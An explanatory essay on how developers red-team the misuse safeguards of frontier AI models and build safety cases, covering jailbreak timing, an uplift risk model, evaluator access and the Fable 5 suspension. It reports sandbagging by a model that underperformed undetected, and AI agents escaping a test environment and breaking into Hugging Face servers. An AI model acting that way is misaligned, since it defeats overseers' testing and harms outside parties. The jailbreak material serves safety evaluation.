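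The curve contains information that the time to first success leaves out. Suppose Ann gets one answer every five hours, while Ben gets nothing for 50 hours and then finds a universal jailbreak. Ann succeeds first, but an attacker who needs 100 answers would take 500 hours with Ann's method and little more than 50 with Ben's.

Account bans would disrupt this measurement, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore leaves accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores for each ban. A separate team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts to find out how much time to add, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If replacing an account takes two days, the developer adds ten days to the score of a tester with five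 would-be bans.

The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond what the red team tried. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this extrapolation is difficult and recommend continuing to test throughout deployment.

### The uplift model

The *uplift model* converts the delay into an estimate of added harm. It uses these quantities:

- **a** is the expected number of attempts a year. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.
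- **D** is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- **T** is the time an attacker invests before stopping, and **f(t)** is its probability density, which describes how likely different amounts of time are.
- **p_none(t)**, **p_pre(t)** and **p_post(t)** are the chances that an attempt lasting time t succeeds with no AI assistant, with the unprotected model, and with the protected model.
- **Q** is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unprotected model.
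- **E(r)** is the total time an attacker needs to get around the safeguards for r requests, taken from the evasion curves.

The expected harm without the assistant, the expected harm with the protected assistant, and the uplift U are:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

Each integral runs over all times from zero upwards, averaging the chance of success over attackers who give up early and those who persist.

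The paper's equation for R_none uses p_pre, the success curve for the unprotected model. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's definitions imply that the equation should use p_none, as the formula above does. With p_pre, the uplift could never be greater than zero, because safeguards can only slow attackers down.

The red-team results enter through the curve for the protected model:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

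For example, an attacker who makes five requests a day needs 20 days to get 100 answers from the unprotected model. If getting around the safeguards for those requests adds 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days with the protected model to have the same chance of success.

If the safeguards are strong enough, this formula can give the protected model negative uplift, meaning it appears less useful to an attacker than having no AI. An attacker would then stop using the model, so a developer shouldn't count the negative uplift as a benefit.

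### An invented example

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success if the attacker persists long enough, and no chance otherwise. The integral is then 5% multiplied by the share of attackers who persist that long.

| | No AI | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who persist long enough | 6% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
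| Successes added by the model | none | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The safeguards remove 0.3 of the 0.34 successes a year that the unprotected model would add, leaving about 0.04. If the developer's limit is 0.05 extra successes a year, the developer can release the model. But if 15% of attackers persist despite the safeguards, instead of 10%, the model adds 0.09 successes a year and exceeds the limit. The uplift is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so a modest error in either can more than double it.

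The example also shows that safeguards that take seven hours to break can provide little protection. The percentages in the table roughly fit attackers who give up at a steady rate, after 4.3 months on average, if an attack takes 4 months with the unprotected model, 10 months with safeguards and 12 months without AI. To match the table, safeguards therefore have to add six months to an attack. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find, and then works for every request, adds about one working day. That delay would reduce the share of attackers who persist by less than half a percentage point, from the 40% expected with the unprotected model.

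A novice would probably take longer than the institute's specialists. But even if novices took 50 times as long, or about two months of full-time work, 25% of attackers would persist and the model would add 0.19 successes a year.

Safeguards can add much more time if attackers have to keep breaking them. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its defences every 24 hours. If it closed each jailbreak after three answers, an attacker who needed 100 answers would have to find 34 jailbreaks, which would take about 240 hours at seven hours each. A developer that can't patch quickly shouldn't count this extra time.

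Some researchers express uplift as a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the chance of a successful attack with AI by the chance without it. In the paper's example, that ratio is about 1.7 with safeguards. A developer can't judge total harm from the ratio alone, because it would be the same whether attackers made 20 attempts a year or 20,000.

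### Whether the assumptions hold

A red team that tests only obviously harmful requests can overstate the delay, because some questions that are useful to attackers may look like ordinary science and get answered without a jailbreak. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and access to leading models from 2025. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse. This suggests that novices can get a lot of help before they reach a question that the safeguards are designed to stop. It doesn't show that the safeguards failed, because the problems came from benchmarks and companies may not have meant to block many of them.

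Clymer and colleagues admit that writing representative requests is harder when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless uses, reasoning that an attacker who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

The testers also have to be at least as capable as the attackers. *Safety Cases* points out that to argue this, a developer must first identify the likely attackers, their resources and their motivation. Clymer and colleagues make the comparison much easier by restricting the claim to novices. They would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. Testers could also search for published jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice might.

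Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the assumption about skill. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best performance. But people may improve with practice, and a novice could also have another AI model search for jailbreaks.

The number of attempts may also change. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to try than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. In one of the paper's scenarios with more capable AI, the rate of attempts doubles for the less expert groups. In the invented example, if a protected model raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30, it would add 0.09 successes a year instead of 0.04, even though the safeguards were just as hard to break.

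Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. One reason they gave in May 2025 was that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That is less convincing now that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra can underperform without detection when told to. Their other reason, which is still plausible, was that a model would need an unusual set of goals to refuse testers and then help novices cause mass harm.

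The assumption that harm develops slowly seems more doubtful. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month is too slow if an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

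Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that if AI agents can attack at machine speed without human guidance, the number of attacks may depend on the AI's abilities instead of the number of attackers. The uplift model therefore fits a novice who spends months in a laboratory better than it fits automated hacking.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

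Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less useful, a loss called the "jailbreak tax". A developer might hope for such a loss, and it is plausible because a model dealing with a complicated jailbreak may answer the actual question less well.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. On five benchmarks, mainly in biology, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at maximum reasoning.

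One automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's ability by just 2%. It got past Anthropic's classifiers between 92% and 100% of the time on the three protected models, though the researchers tested this with only 25 harmful prompts. Making the attack better at avoiding the classifiers didn't make the model's answers worse. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on attacks meaningfully reducing a model's ability.

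The jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on difficult science questions and 12.0% on a biology test that relied mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment in which Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on a longer task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%.

The study may also understate the loss for a novice. Its questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers tried ten ways of asking with each jailbreak and kept the best score. An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't reliably tell which of the ten works best.

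Even so, a developer would take a large risk by counting on the loss. If it assumed that jailbreaks reduce an attacker's chance of success by 33.1%, the protected model in the invented example would add only about 0.007 successes a year, instead of 0.04. With the 7.7% loss, it would add 0.032. Most of the apparent safety would have come from applying a weak model's result to a strong one. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a fully satisfactory answer as just as useful as one from the unprotected model.

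### Whether the inputs are just guesses

All the numbers in the example were invented, and a real developer's might not be much more reliable. Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation, in which expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They argue that for biological attacks, nobody can observe any of the three. There have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks, so nobody can check the calculation's predictions against what happened. For this reason, they decline to set a numerical limit for biology.

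They do produce numbers for hacking, where there are records of real attacks. They estimate that public access to the most capable models could add about $68 billion of harm a year. But they start from a figure for worldwide cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and their estimates of how much restricting access would help are their own judgement, with no source. The only result they stand firmly by is that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year.

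Forecasters have had one direct test of this kind of judgement. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues reported its results, researchers asked 77 people to predict them, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the median predictions with what happened:

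| Success in the core laboratory tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although virologists knew the most about the work. The groups were too small to establish that forecasting skill matters more than expertise. But a developer that had used the median forecast in an uplift model would have overestimated novices' success with AI about fivefold. This error would have made the developer too cautious, but nobody knows whether the next forecasting error would do the same.

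Trials can replace some of the guesses. Hong and colleagues measured success against time with and without AI models, which is close to the data needed to estimate p_pre and p_none. Participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those without, but the researchers found no significant difference in the time taken for other tasks. The trial can't show how many people would attack or how long they would persist.

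Estimates of the overall risk are very uncertain too. Righetti puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%). That rises to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack, and if developers took no further precautions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. The similarity between these estimates is only mildly reassuring, because people who read the same evidence can make the same mistakes.

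Clymer and colleagues accept much of this objection. They call their work a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is usually better than none. A developer can choose cautious inputs, though the researchers warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly. They also think some cases don't need such a model. If breaking the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save, experts can see that the safeguards are working.

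Their reply is convincing if the developer is choosing between safeguards. Doubling the number of attempts or the damage from each one doubles every estimate of harm, but doesn't change which safeguard is better. The reply is much less convincing if the developer wants to show that risk is below a fixed limit, because the same doubling could push the estimate over the limit. A developer that makes such a claim should publish its inputs and show which plausible changes to them would reverse the decision.

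*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum post, warns that asking researchers to build an argument for safety may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. The post quotes Clymer, who expects most of the value of safety cases to come from making researchers think more clearly. Researchers can get that benefit even if the safety case's inputs are inaccurate, but clearer thinking alone doesn't justify releasing a model.

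### How confident a developer can be in the argument

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish inability cases, which argue that a model can't help an attacker, from "red teamed" cases, which depend on the model's protections. An inability case avoids most of the guesses that the uplift model requires, because if the AI model can't help, it doesn't matter how many people attack or how long they persist. For a red-teamed case, Shah and colleagues propose that testers identify the argument's assumptions and look for situations where those assumptions fail.

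*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Google DeepMind gives more detail than other companies about what goes into its safety cases, including the likelihood of misuse and how much its protections reduce risk. But the company doesn't state how confident it must be in a safety case or how large a safety margin it requires.

Confidence in an argument is different from the probability stated in its conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with weather forecasting. A forecaster can predict that tomorrow will probably be sunny and also know how often such forecasts are wrong. Similarly, a developer might claim that a model adds at most 0.04 successful attacks a year and be 95% confident in the reasoning behind that claim. The developer could also make a weaker claim with more confidence.

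Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of calculating confidence on a small part of a safety case about hacking, with seven components that all had to be true. The *product* method multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes that the components are independent. The *sum of doubts* method adds the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. Both methods required 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% overall.

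They doubt that developers could often be that confident, especially about future events. They also tried having language models act as the expert panel so that outsiders could repeat the process. This might make the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, since one could hold if another failed.

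Clymer and colleagues' outline has 11 claims that don't rest on further claims, including those about the requests, the testers and the speed of the developer's response. If a developer were 95% confident in each, multiplying these confidence levels would give 57% confidence in the whole argument. Adding up the 5% doubts and subtracting the total from 100% would give 45%, the lowest possible figure. If the claims tended to be true or false together, the figure could be as high as 95%.

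A developer should include this doubt in its risk estimate. In the invented example, the protected model adds 0.04 successes a year if the argument is right. Suppose that if the argument is wrong, the safeguards do nothing and the model adds 0.34. With 95% confidence in the argument, the expected number is 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.34, or 0.055, which is above the developer's limit of 0.05. With 57% confidence, it is about 0.17. Strengthening the weakest claims in the argument would then reduce the estimate far more than improving the safeguards further.

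## Who decides that testing may stop

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend further testing of a model, but the company's leadership decides whether to release it. The people who want to sell the model therefore decide when it has had enough testing. A developer usually chooses the testers, the budget, the deadline and the definition of success, and sees the results before anybody outside does. CSET points out that a company's predictions about the harm its model might do determine who joins the red team and which scenarios they try.

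A developer that decides when to stop its own testing can weaken the test without being dishonest. Suppose it plans 300 expert hours, and after 200 the experts have found nothing and the launch is a week away. If the developer stops now, it has a clean result and launches on time. Another 100 hours would make the result only slightly more impressive, and might turn up a jailbreak that takes a month to fix.

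Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse. Legal liability might instead encourage thorough testing, because a company would have to pay for the harm its model causes. But CSET notes that the harm from a model's outputs is difficult to quantify.

### What the EU's code asks for

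The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets detailed terms for testing general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or large-scale hacking. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the code's lead drafters published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

The code requires that evaluators have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. At eight hours a day, that is 160 hours per tester, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that OpenAI's outside experts each spent on GPT-4.

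However, those 160 hours include preparation and analysis. In Ofcom's hypothetical exercise, running the attacks took 55 of 143 person-days. With the same split, each tester would have about 62 hours for attacks. An equally skilled tester working alone would probably miss a universal jailbreak that took one of Anthropic's bounty hunters 100 hours to find.

Under the code, evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its internal activity and written reasoning. They also need enough computing power, and engineers who can fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. If a company's safety claim depends heavily on its safeguards, the company must attack them more broadly and deeply.

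The code's standard of rigour covers several of the problems that make clean results misleading. Companies can meet it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and a record of how the test differs from real use.

Companies must normally use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. There was talk of dropping this requirement during drafting, but the final version kept it, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. An independent evaluator can't depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise, it could watch an attack develop and block it before the evaluators reported anything.

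A company can skip external evaluation in two cases. One is when the model is about as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the full process. To show this, the company must establish that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no other reason to expect more risk. Developers also use benchmarks to decide which models need expert testing, and this check can fail in the same ways.

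A company can also decide that the risk is acceptable if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account. This allowance for a shortage of experts is sensible, though it is hardest to justify for the rarest specialties, where an outside opinion may be most useful.

The code specifies a good deal about how to test, but even a company that meets all these terms judges the results by its own criteria for acceptable risk. Regulators have some information with which to question that judgment, because before release the company must submit a report that includes its external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

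### American promises and British guidance

The main federal document in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

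California has gone further with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It sets no minimum testing time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes federal legislation covering testing, auditing and evaluators based inside companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises much of the essay but agrees that states should be free to set stricter rules and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

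Britain's guidance doesn't settle who decides when testing may stop either. Ofcom's estimate of testing time comes from a discussion paper, so no developer has to meet it. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long it takes to break safeguards, but it isn't a regulator and doesn't license models.

### How much outside testers get to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company months earlier. Testing this late also gives evaluators little chance to check the company's own monitoring and controls.

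Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let evaluators work more closely with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the second:

| | Outside testers | Time or access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | 50 experts | 10 to 40 hours each | Too short for the slowest attacks |
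| Anthropic, from October 2026 | A METR team, plus SecureBio and Accenture | Employee-like access for METR | The company can require some redactions |
| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research | First phase of embedded assessments | Less than employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz |

The METR team at Anthropic has six people, who use company equipment and internal tools. If all six spent 20 business days only attacking one model, they would put in 960 hours, about a fifth of the estimated 4,720 hours in Anthropic's 2025 bounty campaign. They also have to examine procedures and internal uses of the models, so their work can't replace a large red-teaming campaign. It may be most useful for checking whether the company ran its own campaigns properly. Kaur proposes a similar role for independent evaluators, who would judge whether a test's design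 is good enough for the claim the developer wants to make.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Some redactions are reasonable, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. But readers need to know that something is missing and whether it would change the conclusion.

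Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

The most serious problem is that a company can end an evaluator's access whenever it likes, which gives the evaluator a reason to avoid findings that would make the company do so. A law that guaranteed access would help. Without one, a company could at least agree to publish its reasons whenever it ends an evaluator's access, and let the evaluator publish a reply. Friendships could also make an evaluator lenient, but this is less serious because other evaluators could check its work.

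### Rules fixed before the results

A developer can limit its own discretion by deciding, before it sees any results, when testing will stop. Kaur recommends recording in advance which harms the test covers, what failure rate it should detect, how the testers will choose prompts, and how the results will affect the decision. Kaur compares this to medicine, where regulators came to require trials planned this way after disasters such as thalidomide.

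For a safeguard claim about biological weapons, a hypothetical developer might commit itself to these terms:

- The harm is a single jailbreak that answers at least six of eight listed questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.
- On fixed prompts, the acceptable failure rate is below one in 1,000, which takes 2,995 independent prompts without a failure to show with 95% confidence.
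- Three teams that share no information each spend at least 100 hours on attacks.
- If a team gets answers to four or five of the questions, it receives another 100 hours.
- If a team succeeds, the developer fixes the weakness and three new teams start again.
- The developer reports every campaign, including those it abandoned.

The definition of a successful attack needs to be set before testing begins, because small changes to it can reverse the result. When bounty hunters attacked the production version of Anthropic's classifiers, one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, and none got answers to all eight. A company that chose its definition after testing could truthfully report either one serious failure or none.

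The number of teams depends on how much evidence the developer wants. If a campaign catches 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of acceptable ones, it takes three clean campaigns to reduce the odds that a model is dangerous a hundredfold.

Reporting every campaign prevents a different error. Suppose a dangerous model faces up to five such campaigns, the developer stops at the first clean one, and its fixes between campaigns don't help. The model has about a 41% chance of eventually getting a clean result. If the fifth campaign is clean and the developer reports only that one, readers will think the odds that the model is dangerous have fallen by a factor of nine. With all five results, they would see that the odds have risen by a factor of 729. Stopping at the first clean result does much less damage when readers can also see the earlier results.

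A developer can also ignore its own plan, so it should give a dated copy to an outside evaluator before testing starts. The plan should restrict the developer's reasons for stopping early but let the developer continue for any reason, so that testers can follow up a danger that nobody expected.

### What a test report should contain

Kaur has written a reporting template for clean results, which a developer would complete for each model and each kind of harm before using the result in a safety case. These are the main fields:

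| Field | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Whether the test covers the danger in the safety claim |
| Method and trial unit | Whether the developer counted messages from one campaign as separate trials |
| Number of trials and failures | The failure rate and its upper limit |
| Answers per prompt and correlation between prompts | Whether similar or repeated prompts make the sample look larger than it is |
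| Smallest detectable difference, chosen in advance, and the chance of detecting it | Whether the test could have noticed the improvement the developer claims |
| Evidence threshold, with assumed costs and prior odds | Whether the decision would change under less favourable assumptions |
| Success rates against dangerous and acceptable models | Whether a clean result is informative |
| Likelihood ratio and the claim it supports | Whether the developer claims more than the evidence supports |
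| Results on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks | Whether the model refuses only familiar wording |
| Whether the harm may be too rare to test for | Whether the developer needs other evidence of safety |

In Anthropic's 2025 bounty campaign, nobody found a universal jailbreak that the company counted. This is reassuring only if such participants can usually break a system with a known weakness, and readers can't judge that without their success rates on such systems.

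According to Kaur, developers already have most of the information needed to fill in the template. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents showed how closely the trials depended on one another.

The template was designed for any kind of test and lacks separate fields for the testers' hours, skill, pay and access, all of which should be reported for expert campaigns. Without these fields, two reports that each list three clean campaigns could look the same, even if one used specialists with months of access to the unprotected model and the other used newcomers with a weekend and a public chatbot.

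### Anthropic's hold on new models

In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that filter out misuse. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

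Amodei also announced a six-week delay to the company's next model. Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

These decisions are evidence that a developer can delay its products because of poor test results. But the developer still decides when the results are good enough. In his statement about the classifiers, Amodei didn't say which tests they had failed or what result would end the pause. If Anthropic later releases the models, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers met its original standard or the company lowered that standard. Publishing every detail could help attackers, but Anthropic could give its embedded evaluators the standard now and let them report whether it changes.

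The commercial cost is also unclear. Amodei called the delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day of trading can't show whether caution is profitable, but it does suggest that investors won't always punish a company for testing longer, which weakens the excuse that competition leaves a developer no choice. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

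### OpenAI's dismissals and METR

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

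The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

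The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to protect secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. But outside evaluators learn a lot from employees, including which tests the company cut short. The three researchers worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could miss problems even if their formal access stays the same.

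The letter went to several of OpenAI's oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). One was the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations depend on staff who are willing to report bad news.

The EU code asks companies not to retaliate against people who give "competent authorities" information about systemic risks. METR is a private nonprofit, so this wording probably would not cover conversations with it. A company that brings in evaluators should therefore agree with them in writing on which employees can talk to them and what those employees can share. It should also let someone outside the chain of command rule on disputes before anyone loses a job.

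### Whether to require a minimum number of hours

Regulators could take some of these decisions away from developers by requiring a fixed number of expert hours. The main objection is that hours don't measure skill. Experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-classifier design, while a large bounty campaign found none. A company required to buy 1,000 hours could hire the cheapest testers available, or have good testers repeat attacks that had already failed. Better tools also let testers do more in an hour, so any number written into law would soon be out of date.

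Hours have an advantage over skill because outsiders can count them. Requiring a minimum number of hours would also stop a developer from cutting a campaign short as a launch approached. Suppose skilled testers need 100 hours on average to find a certain jailbreak, and their chance of success in each hour is constant. A 40-hour campaign would find it 33% of the time and a 160-hour campaign 80% of the time. Testers who work four times as fast would reach 80% in 40 hours, so skill can make up for a shorter campaign, but a developer with ordinary testers and a short deadline lacks both skill and time.

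The case for a minimum number of hours is strong if nobody treats it as a target. Regulators should set the minimum for each independent team, not for the total, because a developer could otherwise reach 1,000 hours by having 100 people spend ten hours each. They should also count only teams that have caught a positive control of realistic difficulty, which makes it harder to fill the hours with cheap labour.

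The minimum should apply only to clean results. If a team breaks the safeguards in ten minutes, the developer already knows it has to fix them. Continuing for another 99 hours would waste time the team could spend testing the repair.

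## What testing after release has shown

Before release, a few hundred people at most attack a model. Afterwards, anyone with an account can try, with no deadline, including people with ideas the testers never had. The developer also adjusts the safeguards, and customers find new uses for the model. A clean result from before release therefore becomes less reliable over time, because it describes what certain people could do to one version of the system with the attacks they knew.

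A jailbreak written for one model can still work on its successor. *Security Stress Test* (2026), published by FAR.AI, describes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in which a public jailbreak for its predecessor worked unchanged. Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

Some of the people searching for jailbreaks mean harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their attacks. They also mention a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although the model had held up when FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks using known attacks.

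### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. As with the later 5.1 versions, Fable was the public model with strong safeguards, and Mythos went only to trusted partners, in this case for defensive security work. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

In the weeks before release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

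The institute had not found a universal jailbreak, but its red-team lead, Xander Davies, reported substantial progress towards one. He wrote on release day that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as adding that after two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes allowed several steps of malicious action with software tools.

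Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. Nolan also mentions reports that officials worried about unauthorised Chinese access, so the jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting.

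On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concludes that the technique gave access to routine defensive work but none of the model's unique hacking abilities.

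Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic had reportedly promised the government that it would collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI had agreed to a government request to show GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before releasing it more widely.

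### Whether the earlier testing fell short

One interpretation is that Anthropic stopped testing too soon, since Amazon's finding reached the White House within two days of release. If thousands of hours of red-teaming missed something outsiders found so quickly, more hours might have caught it.

The institute's work supports this interpretation better than Amazon's does. In two days, the institute's testers went from extracting single answers to sometimes getting the model to take several malicious steps. They were still making progress, so they had good reason to continue. The testing plan described earlier for a hypothetical developer would have given them another 100 hours after a partial success like this.

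Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which counts against the idea that a serious weakness was easy to find. But the public had only had about three days to attack the model by then. FAR.AI later searched for one and also found none, but it used only fixed attacks.

The other interpretation is that Anthropic's safety claim never covered failures as minor as Amazon's. The company claimed that universal jailbreaks would take a lot of resources to find and that narrower ones would give attackers little. If people already expected narrow jailbreaks, finding one should hardly change their estimate of the chance of a universal one.

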